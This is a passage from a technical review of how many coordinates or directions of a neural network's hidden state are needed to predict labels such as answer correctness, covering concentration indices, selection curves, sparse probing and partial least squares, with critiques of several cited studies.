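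Researchers disagree about how common superposition is in large language models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the many interpretable directions that sparse autoencoders find as direct evidence of it, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in these models a hypothesis. The more cautious view seems better supported, because researchers choose how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, so finding more directions than dimensions is partly a consequence of the method. Interpretable latents that influence the model's behaviour are stronger evidence than the number of directions.

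### Does one probability mean few coordinates?

There is a tempting argument that outcome information must be compact:

1. The probability of a binary outcome is one number.
2. That number summarises everything the state reveals about the outcome.
3. Therefore a few coordinates are enough to predict the outcome.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 2 is also true. If p(h) is the probability of success given the state h, then among all states with p(h) = 0.7, 70% of cases succeed, whatever else differs between those states, so no further detail of h can improve the prediction. This applies to one binary outcome at a time. Predicting which of K results will occur takes up to K − 1 numbers, and the probability of a correct answer may not help predict other outcomes, such as the answer's length.

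Step 3 doesn't follow, because p(h) may depend on every coordinate. Suppose failures in B average 0 on each coordinate, successes average 0.2, and the two are equally common. Then

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 0.2(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀₀)))

This is one number, but all 100 coordinates contribute equally to it. A probe restricted to 50 of them has an AUC of 0.841, and one restricted to ten has 0.673. A probe can even need every coordinate to predict better than chance. Suppose 100 independent coordinates are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and a case succeeds exactly when an even number of them are positive. Then p(h) is always 0 or 1, but given any 99 of the coordinates, the chance of success is still 50%.

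The argument also fails if step 3 refers to directions. One direction is enough for B because p(h) depends on h only through a weighted sum. In the two-requirements example, p(h) is still one number, but calculating it takes two directions.

The argument does hold for the output of a network trained to predict success, because the final unit gives one number and is a single coordinate. The earlier layers can hold the information used to compute that number in any of the four structures.

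### One direction against 1,024 dimensions

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared one direction with a full probe on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 coordinates per layer. The label was the type of task, not an outcome. Half of the 400 prompts were maths problems, labelled reasoning, and half were trivia questions, labelled factual recall. Nabi matched prompt lengths between the two groups and used five-fold cross-validation.

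At the best layer, a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, separated the groups with an AUC of 1.000 and an accuracy of 99.75%. The full 1,024-dimensional probe scored the same. Nabi takes this as evidence against an encoding in several directions, because the full probe could have combined them to do better.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the full probe was linear and so also computed a single weighted sum. Nabi also tested the probe's own weight vector as a second "direction", and it matched the full probe because the two rank cases identically. It is more informative that a plain difference in averages did as well as the fitted weights, but even this is a weak test when both scores are at the maximum. In the middle layers, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.75 although both separated the groups almost perfectly, so more than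 one direction could separate them.

A classifier using weighted word counts from the prompt also predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.991, which left little room for the hidden state to improve prediction. Since Nabi didn't test single coordinates, the result is compatible with a structure like A's or B's.

In the second half of the paper, Nabi compared the base model with a public version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The AUC stayed at 1.000, but the old and new difference-in-averages directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.453 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the new direction was still related to the old one. If outcome directions move in the same way, further training could make a list of informative coordinates out of date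 even if no information were lost. Nabi tested only one small model and one retrained version, so we don't know how much movement is typical.

### Features that need more than one direction

There is better evidence that some features can't be reduced to one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude could vary independently. Dog breeds, with a separate direction for each breed, would never be active together. If no such split exists, the feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional.

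To look for these features, Engels and colleagues grouped a sparse autoencoder's latents by the similarity of their directions and reconstructed the representation from one group at a time. They then rotated the axes within each two-dimensional plane and estimated the mutual information between the two coordinates. The estimate would be near zero at any angle where the coordinates were independent. For GPT-2's days of the week, it never fell below 0.95 bits. The days, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

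The circles affect the model's answers on some tasks. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In its early layers, moving the state to another day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole state. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have circular features without being able to do the task.

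A circle is curved but lies in a flat plane, so two weighted sums give the position of any point on it. Engels and colleagues therefore call these features linear in one sense and nonlinear in another. The number of directions a probe needs also depends on the label. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, one direction is enough to separate Monday from the rest, because Monday is the furthest point in its own direction, but no single direction in the plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. A researcher who tested only the label "Monday" would need just one direction, even though the feature is two-dimensional.

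Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Days and months are cyclic, so a circle is an obvious way for a network to represent them. These results show that a feature can need several directions, but they don't make a circle likely for success and failure, which aren't cyclic.

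## Measuring how few dimensions are enough

There are two ways to measure how few dimensions are enough to predict an outcome. One is to score every coordinate separately and summarise the scores in a single number, a concentration index. The other is to train probes on fewer and fewer coordinates, or directions, and see when the prediction gets worse. An index is quicker to compute, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of how many coordinates a probe needs.

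### Concentration indices

Let sⱼ be the score of coordinate j, such as its squared correlation with the outcome. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σⱼ sⱼ)² / Σⱼ sⱼ²

If m coordinates have the same score s and the rest have zero, the participation ratio is (ms)²/(ms²) = m, so it works as an effective number of coordinates. In representation A, the only non-zero score is 0.5, and the ratio is 0.5²/0.5² = 1. In B, all 100 scores are 0.0099, and the ratio is 100.

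The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also be applied to the scores. With d scores in ascending order, it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − d − 1)s₍ᵢ₎ / (d Σᵢ s₍ᵢ₎)

It is 0 if all the scores are equal and (d − 1)/d if one coordinate has the whole total.

Completeness is based on entropy. Dividing each score by the total gives shares pⱼ that add up to 1, and then

completeness = 1 − H(p)/log d, where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

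A has a completeness of 1, and B has a completeness of 0.

Two other indices use only the best two coordinates. The mutual information gap subtracts the second-best coordinate's mutual information with the label from the best coordinate's, then divides the difference by the label's entropy. The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) takes the same difference using a prediction score, such as accuracy, instead of mutual information.

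These indices can give conflicting results. Representation D consists of A's informative coordinate and 99 copies of it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 3 added. Each copy has an AUC of only 0.673.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of squared correlations | 1 | 100 | 84 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.99 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.49 | 0 | 0.42 |
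| SAP score (accuracy) | 0.34 | 0 | 0.22 |

D is almost as spread out as B by the first three indices, but closer to A by the two gap indices. Both descriptions are fair, because D's information is in many coordinates but one of them is enough. If D had two clean copies instead of one, both gap indices would drop to 0, although a single coordinate would still be enough.

The indices also depend on which score is used. For five coordinates with correlations of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the participation ratio is 4.5 if the scores are the correlations and 3.2 if the scores are their squares. B and C have the same values on all five indices because their separate scores are the same.

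Sampling noise is a bigger problem in practice, because uninformative coordinates never have a measured squared correlation of exactly zero. With 500 cases, the measured participation ratio of A is about 1.9 instead of 1. If A is part of a representation with 4,096 coordinates, the ratio is about 250. Pure noise gives a ratio of about a third of the number of coordinates, so a high ratio may only mean that there is little signal. The researcher can shuffle the labels to get the average of each sum under pure noise and subtract it before taking the ratio, but the corrected ratio is unstable when the signal is weak.

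Completeness comes from research on disentangled representations, in which each property of the input has its own coordinate. It is part of the DCI score (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which is normally calculated from how important each coordinate is to a trained predictor. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 180 image models on pictures in which an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. Even the model with the best DCI score mixed the two properties in each of two coordinates. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that treats properties as independent can fit correlated data perfectly only by mixing them. Success is usually correlated with difficulty, so an outcome could appear spread across several coordinates for the same reason.

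### Indices that ignore the outcome

"Participation ratio" has another common meaning, which is easy to confuse with the one above. The formula is the same, but the scores are the variances along the principal components:

PR = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

This measures how many directions the representation varies along. It doesn't use the outcome labels, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. The ratio is 99 for both A and B, because a rotation doesn't change the variances of the principal components. It is only 23 for D, because all of D's coordinates share a signal. D therefore looks far more spread out than A by the outcome-based ratio, but far less spread out by the variance-based ratio.

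Stable rank, a related index, is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component. In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) check that it is at least 3 before relying on an approximate significance test that can fail when nearly all the variance is in one direction. This is a suitable use of stable rank because the check does not depend on where the outcome information is.

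### Selection curves

A selection curve answers the question directly by plotting a probe's performance against the number of coordinates it may use. To draw one, a researcher should:

1. Set aside test cases, keeping related cases together.
2. Rank the coordinates, or search for good sets of them, using only the training cases.
3. For each size k, fit a new probe to the best k coordinates and score it on the test cases.
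4. For the same k, fit probes to many random sets of k coordinates, and record their average score and how much it varies.

The first curve is "best-k" and the second is "random-k". With ideal rankings and weights, the AUCs for the running examples are:

| k | A, best | A, random | B, either | C, either | D, best | D, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.921 | 0.675 |
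| 10 | 0.921 | 0.542 | 0.673 | 0.627 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| 50 | 0.921 | 0.711 | 0.841 | 0.660 | 0.921 | 0.912 |
| 100 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

If the best-k curve is high and the random-k curve is much lower, as in A, the information is in a few coordinates. Large variation between random sets is another sign of this. In A, a random set scores 0.921 if it includes the one informative coordinate and 0.5 if it doesn't.

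If the two curves rise slowly together, as in B, the information is spread out and each coordinate adds something. In C, they also rise together, but they level off early because the coordinates share noise. Any ten coordinates of C achieve most of the full score, which is low.

In D, one coordinate is enough, but so are 50 random ones, because their independent noise averages out. Finding a small set that works therefore doesn't show that the other coordinates lack the information. A researcher can check by removing the best coordinates and fitting a new probe to the rest. Without the best coordinate, the probe's AUC is still 0.912 in D but drops to 0.5 in A.

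Random-k can even beat best-k if the ranking scores each coordinate separately. Suppose 50 coordinates are exact copies of each other with a d′ of 1, and another 50 have a d′ of 0.9 and independent noise. The ten highest-scoring coordinates are all copies, so together their AUC is only 0.760, the same as for one copy. Ten random coordinates typically include five of the independent ones and reach an AUC of about 0.94.

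### Selecting on the test cases

Step 2 must not use the test cases, because the selected coordinates would then look good on those cases partly by luck. Suppose 500 cases have 4,096 coordinates, none of which is related to the outcome. A researcher ranks the coordinates on all 500 cases, then uses half the cases to decide which way each coordinate points and the other half to test the sum of the best k. The true AUC is 0.5 for every k, but the researcher would typically get:

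| k | 1 | 10 | 50 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent AUC | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The last figure is correct because using all the coordinates involves no selection. The representation holds no information, but the curve seems to show that 50 coordinates hold it and the rest only add noise. A random-k curve would stay at 0.5 throughout, but it wouldn't reveal the mistake, because A also produces a high best-k and a low random-k. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the ranking, would reveal it.

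Choosing k is also selection, so the highest score on a test curve is biased upward, like the test score of the best layer. Nested cross-validation solves this too.

### Searching for good subsets

Testing every subset of a representation's coordinates is impossible, since 768 coordinates have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets. A greedy search tests far fewer by starting with the best single coordinate and repeatedly adding whichever one improves the prediction most. Selecting 50 of 768 coordinates this way still requires training more than 37,000 probes.

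Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a way to train only one. For each value v of the label, their probe fits a multivariate normal distribution to the representations with that value, with mean μᵥ and covariance Σᵥ. To get a probe for a subset C of the coordinates, it is enough to delete the other entries from μᵥ and Σᵥ, because any subset of jointly normal variables is also jointly normal. Bayes' rule then gives

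p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) · N(h_C; μᵥ,C, Σᵥ,C)

where N is the normal density. Each value has its own covariance, so this probe can also detect differences in spread and correlation, which a linear probe misses. But a greedy search would probably not find the exclusive-or pair, because neither of its coordinates helps until the other is included.

"Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection" looked for grammatical properties, such as tense and number, in representations of words from 36 languages. The representations came from BERT and from fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context. The study fit the probe on training data, chose coordinates on validation data, and measured the result on test data. Most properties could be read from a few coordinates, roughly 35 of 768 for BERT and 10 for fastText. Two BERT coordinates were enough to largely separate the English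 past and present tenses.

These counts depend on what is considered enough, since the curves flatten gradually. Each plotted score is also a running maximum, the best score of any subset found so far, so the curves can't fall as coordinates are added. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plotted the scores this way because their raw estimates of information fell after a certain number of coordinates. Adding a coordinate can't reduce the true information, so the fall was an error in the probe's estimates. They attribute it to coordinates that are not normally distributed.

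Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced the normal distributions with a probe that can be linear. They trained it on random subsets of coordinates, with the others set to zero, so that one set of weights would work for any subset. They tested it on 29 combinations of language and grammatical property. For six of these, they also trained a new probe for every subset. The table gives the average share of the uncertainty about the label that each probe removed, using random subsets of BERT's coordinates.

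| Random coordinates | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe for each subset | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| One probe for all subsets | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The top row is a random-k curve. The bottom row shows why refitting matters. The shared probe recovers only about 40% of the available information with 10 coordinates but nearly all of it with 500. An ordinary linear probe trained on all 768 coordinates did even worse. Over all 29 combinations, it scored −0.28 with 10 random coordinates, which is worse than using no probe, because it made confident mistakes.

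BERT's grammatical information therefore resembles D more than A. About 35 well-chosen coordinates are enough to read most of it, but 250 random ones also give 86% of what the full vector gives. The two figures come from different sets of properties and probes, so the comparison is rough.

### Sparse probing in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) drew selection curves for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most k non-zero weights. The probes took as input the units inside each layer, which have a privileged basis, rather than the residual stream.

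They compared several ways to choose the k neurons. The simplest ranks neurons by the difference between their class averages. Another, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, then retrains and repeats, reducing k from 256 to 1. For small k, they could also use an exact algorithm, which guarantees the best subset of the neurons it considers. To save time, they first discarded neurons with small differences between class averages, which could remove suppressors before the search begins.

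A single neuron was enough to detect some properties. In the middle layers, for example, individual neurons responded almost only to French text or to code in the Go programming language. Other properties required combining several neurons. In an early layer, three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but their sum separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else tested. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average. The representation of programming languages became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while that of parts of speech hardly changed.

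A curve can start low at k = 1 and rise quickly for more than one reason. The neurons may each hold a noisy version of the same property, as the "social security" neurons do, or the property may combine simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer". The three neurons together would predict the label well, but no single one would. Success can also combine simpler properties. In the two-requirements example, the curve would improve from k = 1 to k = 2 because each requirement has its own coordinate.

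Sparse probing also searches for the smallest set of neurons that works, so it can miss important ones that duplicate those already chosen. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the chosen neurons and searching again until no useful neurons are left.

### When random subsets are enough

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) focused on random-k in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They kept random subsets of the neurons in the layer before the output of image-recognition networks, and trained linear probes on them for new classification tasks. With 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet50, a common network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 (pictures in ten categories) was within 5% of the full layer's. Results varied little between random subsets, so the useful neurons were spread across the layer.

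Their measure of diffused redundancy is

DR = 1 − f/d

where f is the smallest number of random neurons whose average performance is at least a fraction δ of the full layer's, and d is the number of neurons in the layer. With δ = 0.9, ResNet50 had a DR of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, so about 205 random neurons were enough. On a task with 102 kinds of flower, its DR was only 0.20. The same layer can therefore be highly redundant for one label and not for another.

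For a binary outcome, δ = 0.9 is too lenient, because guessing gives a large fraction of the full accuracy. B's full accuracy is 84.1%, and 90% of that is 75.7%, which any 49 of its 100 coordinates can reach. B would therefore have a DR of 0.51, even though half its coordinates hold only half of its squared d′. Comparing how far each score is above chance, or comparing squared d′ directly, is better.

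Nanda and colleagues also tested possible causes of the redundancy. Narrower layers were less redundant. When the final layer had only eight neurons, a probe needed about 90% of them. Training methods that make neurons less correlated, or switch some off at random, hardly affected redundancy. So the width of the layer seems to matter more than any pressure to duplicate information.

Random subsets of more than about 20% of the neurons did nearly as well as the same number of top principal components, and clearly better than the same number of random directions. In an arbitrary coordinate system, random coordinates and random directions should do equally well, so this is evidence that the neurons in these networks form a privileged basis.

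Random directions can still be informative about an outcome. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* measured how well single random directions correlate with the error a network will make once fully trained. In a network that predicts surface orientation in photographs from 128 coordinates, the average squared correlation rose from 0.018 to 0.026 during training. If the representation varied equally in every direction, this average could not exceed 1/128, or about 0.008. The error must therefore be associated with directions along which the representation varies a lot. The study found no similar rise for image classification.

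### Results from 2025

Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, fine-tuned BERT on eight language tasks, then kept only two or three of the 768 coordinates of the vector it uses for classification. They sampled many sets at random, chose the best on validation data and scored them on separate test data:

| Task | All 768 | Best pair, validation | Best pair, test |
|---|---|---|---|
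| Film review sentiment | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| Duplicate questions | 90.1 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 53.1 | 60.3 | 54.3 |
| Entailment (small dataset) | 67.5 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Entailment (three classes) | 83.2 | 75.1 | 75.1 |

All figures are accuracies except those for grammatical acceptability, which are correlations multiplied by 100. The scores for the full 768-coordinate vector are from the test data. On validation data, two coordinates seem to beat the full vector by 7.2 points on grammatical acceptability and 2.9 points on the small entailment task. On test data, they score 1.2 points higher on the first task and 2.2 points lower on the second, differences no larger than the variation between training runs of the full model. The three-class task is the only one in the table on which two coordinates were clearly not enough.

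Fukuhata and Kano's largest search covered 75,202 sets of three coordinates, about a thousandth of all possible sets. When they sampled only 75, the best set still scored 94.3 on sentiment and 87.5 on duplicate questions. If so few tries are enough, good sets must be common, so this is another case like D.

Fine-tuning probably explains much of this, as with the single coordinates that Rudman and colleagues tested. The results are therefore weak evidence about outcomes that a model was never trained to predict. Fine-tuning can push each class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If two classes are near two points, almost any coordinate on which the points differ can separate them. When Fukuhata and Kano froze BERT's layers and trained only new output layers, accuracy on sentiment dropped to 78.4% even with the full vector.

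Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, shortened embeddings from models that tailor each text's embedding to a task described in a prompt. Keeping only the first 25% of the coordinates reduced performance very little. Keeping random coordinates gave similar results, so the small loss doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates. gte-Qwen2 produces 3,584 coordinates, but it did nearly as well with eight across five classification tasks. With two, it scored 76.3, slightly more than the smaller model E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its coordinates.

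Other tasks, such as retrieving relevant documents, needed more coordinates than classification did. Using only 512 of gte-Qwen2's coordinates lowered retrieval performance by about 1.5 points, and performance fell steadily as the vectors got shorter. Unlike classification, which depends on one distinction at a time, retrieval depends on many fine ones. Half the coordinates may still be enough for retrieval. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites an experiment by Takeshita and colleagues in which randomly removing up to half of an embedding did little harm to classification or retrieval.

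Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that intrinsic dimension accounts for the difference between tasks. This index also ignores labels and is estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. For gte-Qwen2, it was about 22 with classification prompts and 11 with clustering prompts, compared with 32 to 38 for retrieval and text similarity. The order of the tasks is roughly as expected, but the values are not the number of coordinates each task needs. Classification worked well with eight coordinates, while retrieval needed hundreds to stay near its full score.

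A few coordinates might also be enough to read a success label, since it is a single distinction, like a classification label. But the prompts in these experiments specified which distinction mattered, which doesn't happen when a model simply answers a question.

### Counting directions with partial least squares

Selection curves count coordinates, so rotating the representation changes them. Partial least squares (PLS) gives a similar curve for directions. Its first direction is the one along which the representation has the largest covariance with the label:

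w₁ ∝ Xᵀy

where X holds the centred representations, one per row, and y holds the centred labels. For a binary outcome, w₁ is simply the difference between the class averages. PLS then removes from X whatever the score along w₁ predicts, finds the best direction in the remainder, and repeats. The researcher fits a probe to the first K scores and plots its held-out performance against K. As with coordinates, every step that uses the labels has to stay inside the training folds.

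In both A and B, one direction gives the full AUC of 0.921, so the PLS curve is flat from the start, but their best-k curves are completely different.

But PLS can use more directions than are needed to predict the outcome. In the suppressor pair, the first PLS direction is h₁ alone, with an AUC of 0.760, and adding a second direction raises this to 0.881. The single direction h₁ − 0.8h₂ does equally well, but PLS takes two steps to construct it because the first ignores the correlation between the coordinates. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki make the same point about linear outcomes in general.

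The count can also be too high when a researcher uses PLS to relate a representation to several outcome measures at once. *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* (2025) shows that if the two sets of variables share r dimensions, and r₁ of these are perfectly aligned, there may seem to be up to 2r − r₁ shared dimensions. For example, three shared dimensions could look like six if none were perfectly aligned.

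A PLS curve often falls after its peak because later directions fit noise in the training data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a peak at two to eight directions for answer correctness. The peak's position depends on both the representation and the amount of training data, so it may move if the researcher collects more data.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki developed a test for whether each direction adds anything. It splits the data in half at random J times. Each time, it fits one PLS direction on one half and correlates the predictions with the outcome on the other. After transforming the correlations so that they are closer to normally distributed, it computes

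t = z̄ / (S √(1/J + n₂/n₁))

where z̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the transformed correlations, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test halves. The term n₂/n₁, which is 1 for equal halves, allows for the fact that all the splits reuse the same data. Without it, a researcher could make any result significant by adding more splits. If the first direction passes, the method removes it and tests the next, stopping at the first failure. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki proved that a version with a single split limits false positives over the whole sequence. For the version with many splits, they have only simulations.

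A direction can pass this test and still add little to the prediction. In predicting how pleasant people find different words, the share of variance explained was 0.601 with two directions, 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four. Methods that favour a simple model stopped at two, but the third and fourth directions were significant, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹. Both results are correct because two directions are enough for nearly all of the prediction but don't hold all of the information. A researcher who reports how few directions are enough should therefore also report how much loss was acceptable.

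## What has been found about answer correctness in language models

Four published counts of the dimensions that hold information about answer correctness differ, but they need not conflict, because the researchers counted different things and recorded the model's state at different moments. Xu and colleagues report that about 1% of a layer's coordinates predict a model's success as well as all of them do. Cho and colleagues put the number at two to eight directions, and Armstrong and colleagues use a single direction averaged from fifty questions. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) find that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to detect its false answers.

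### What each count refers to

| | What the paper counts | When it records the state | Reported count | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Coordinates of one layer's hidden state | Before the model answers | About 1% | AUC 0.59–0.73 |
| Cho and colleagues | Directions | After a supplied answer | 2 to 8 | AUC 0.80–0.97 (full probe) |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Directions | After a supplied answer | 1 | AUC 0.693 |
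| Gao and colleagues | Units inside the layers, over the whole model | While the model writes its own answer | 0.001% to 0.035% | Accuracy 70–84% (trivia) |

A probe may need only a few coordinates and also only a few directions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates with independent noise, and 41 of them are higher by the same small amount when the answer is correct. A probe then needs 1% of the coordinates and one direction. For the probe to reach an AUC of 0.67, the average that Xu and colleagues report, each of the 41 coordinates would need a d′ of only 0.10, which is an AUC of 0.53. So each of the coordinates that they call "value neurons" could, alone, predict correctness barely better than chance.

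How well any probe can do depends on when the model's state is recorded. Before the model answers, its state can reflect how hard the question is for it, but not which answer it will sample. After a supplied answer, the state also reflects that answer, which is already either right or wrong. Xu and colleagues found higher scores at the end of the model's own response, where the AUC stayed mostly above 0.8 for four models. That test used a different set of maths problems, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

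### What a flat pruning curve shows

Xu and colleagues trained their probe, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, by temporal-difference learning. This method teaches the probe to make each estimate of success match the next one, and the last estimate match the result. If V(sₜ) is the estimate after t tokens and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the errors are

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) during the answer, and r − V(s_T) at the end

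where γ is a discount so close to 1 that it hardly matters. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. If the estimates for a correct answer are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the errors are 0, 0.2 and 0.2. They add up to 0.4, which is how far the first estimate was from the result.

To measure sparsity, Xu and colleagues used only the first estimate, V(s₀), which is made before the model writes any of the answer. They ranked each coordinate by the total absolute weight connecting it to the hidden units, removed the lowest-ranked coordinates and recalculated the AUC. The AUC stayed roughly constant as they removed more coordinates, on maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks and in models from several families. The most severe pruning removed 99% of the coordinates, so the results support "about 1%" (41 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B) better than the paper's "less than 1%".

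If the unpruned probe is close to the best possible one, a flat curve rules out an even spread with independent noise. With such a spread, keeping 41 of 4,096 coordinates would keep 1% of the squared d′, and an AUC of 0.67 would fall to 0.52. But a flat curve doesn't rule out representations like C or D, in which a small random set of coordinates does nearly as well as the whole. A random-k curve would distinguish these cases from concentration in a few particular coordinates. Xu and colleagues compared value neurons with random coordinates when they set coordinates to zero, but not in their pruning curves.

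The unpruned probe could also be poor. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's first layer has about 4.2 million weights, while 80% of MATH500, one of the main datasets, is only 400 problems. Each solution supplies many states but only one outcome, so the probe could easily overfit. Pruning would then remove noise along with information, and the curve could stay flat even if the discarded coordinates were informative. Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.827 on MATH, though they used a different model and could choose from all its layers. Xu and colleagues concentrated on layers 2 to 4, where less of the information may be available.

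Ranking by weight also depends on the scale of each coordinate. If one coordinate's values are 100 times larger than another's, it needs only a hundredth of the weight to have the same effect. The ranking could therefore discard an informative coordinate just because its values are large. Coordinates in the residual stream do differ greatly in size, and Xu and colleagues don't mention rescaling this probe's inputs. A bad ranking would normally make the curve fall, so it can't by itself explain the flat curve. But the scale problem makes it doubtful that the surviving coordinates are the most informative.

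The same paper has some evidence that scale isn't the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues used a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success, which they estimated by letting the model finish the solution several times. For this probe they rescaled every coordinate within each response, and the pruning curves were again roughly flat. They call the coordinates that remain after pruning "dopamine neurons".

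However, the scores were low to begin with, so they had little room to fall. For Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes in the chance of success averaged 0.28 across layers, counting only paragraphs that changed that chance by more than 0.3. Including changes down to 0.1 reduced the correlation to 0.15.

### Question length as a rival explanation

The number of words in a question predicts success almost as well as the value neurons do. Xu and colleagues compared several predictors on four models and two benchmarks:

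| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Question length | 0.62 |
| Difference-in-averages probe on the full hidden state | 0.60 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

Question length predicted correctness better than value neurons did on both benchmarks for Qwen3.5-0.8B, and came within 0.01 of them for Gemma-3-4B on MATH500. The value neurons were ahead by 0.06 to 0.11 in the other five comparisons, so they probably carry some information beyond length. But length is a weak baseline because it is a single number, and Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-count predictor clearly beat it on MATH.

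The value neurons' average is also biased upward because it uses the best pruning level for each test. Xu and colleagues tried 15 levels and don't describe using separate data to choose among them. If the scores at those levels differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would typically be 0.05 above their average, which is as large as the value neurons' whole advantage over question length. Scores at neighbouring levels are correlated, so the real bias is probably smaller, but averaging over models doesn't remove it.

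The score of 0.67 is for the best level, which could have kept 1% of the coordinates or nearly all of them. The comparison doesn't show which, so 0.67 can't be treated as the score for 1%. The full-state probe's score of 0.60 also doesn't show that fewer coordinates work better, because that probe differs from the value probe in much more than the number of inputs. It is linear, and its weights come from the difference between two averages.

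Xu and colleagues suggest that temporal-difference learning makes a probe less likely to rely on fixed properties of the question than training directly on the final result would. That seems unlikely for the estimate they test, because the state before the answer begins depends only on the prompt and the model. If long questions fail more often, the best estimate of V(s₀) should use length. A better safeguard would be to remove the effect of length from each coordinate, as Di Cicco did, and then redraw the pruning curve.

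The paper's limitations section thanks Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but gives none of its results.

### How many directions a probe needs

The evidence on directions comes from answers that researchers supply. Cho and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They then used partial least squares to find between 1 and 32 directions and trained a probe on the hidden states' scores along those directions.

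Every model's AUC peaked at two to eight directions and then declined. Cho and colleagues treat the decline as evidence that the correctness signal lies in a few directions. They argue that if it were spread across many, adding more directions would not lower the AUC.

But overfitting can also cause a decline like this, and Cho and colleagues give limited labels as the mechanism. The effect appears to be strong in GPT-2, where AUC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, yet a probe on all 768 coordinates scored 0.80. The 32 directions include the first three, so they contain at least as much information, and the decline has to come from the fitting.

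The full probe avoids much of this problem because it has a penalty on large weights. Partial least squares has no such penalty, and with many directions it approaches an ordinary least-squares fit. For a fit of that kind to p coordinates and n training cases, with equal classes and normal noise, a large-sample approximation gives the d′ on new cases as

d′_new = d′² √(1 − p/n) / √(d′² + 4p/n)

where d′ on the right is the best possible value. With one pair of answers per question and a fifth of the questions held out, n is about 1,300. If GPT-2's best possible AUC is 0.80, d′ is 1.19 and the formula gives a d′_new of 0.47, or an AUC of 0.63. This is very close to the measured 0.62. If the best possible AUC were 0.86, the formula would give 0.69. Overfitting could therefore explain at least half of the decline, and perhaps nearly all of it.

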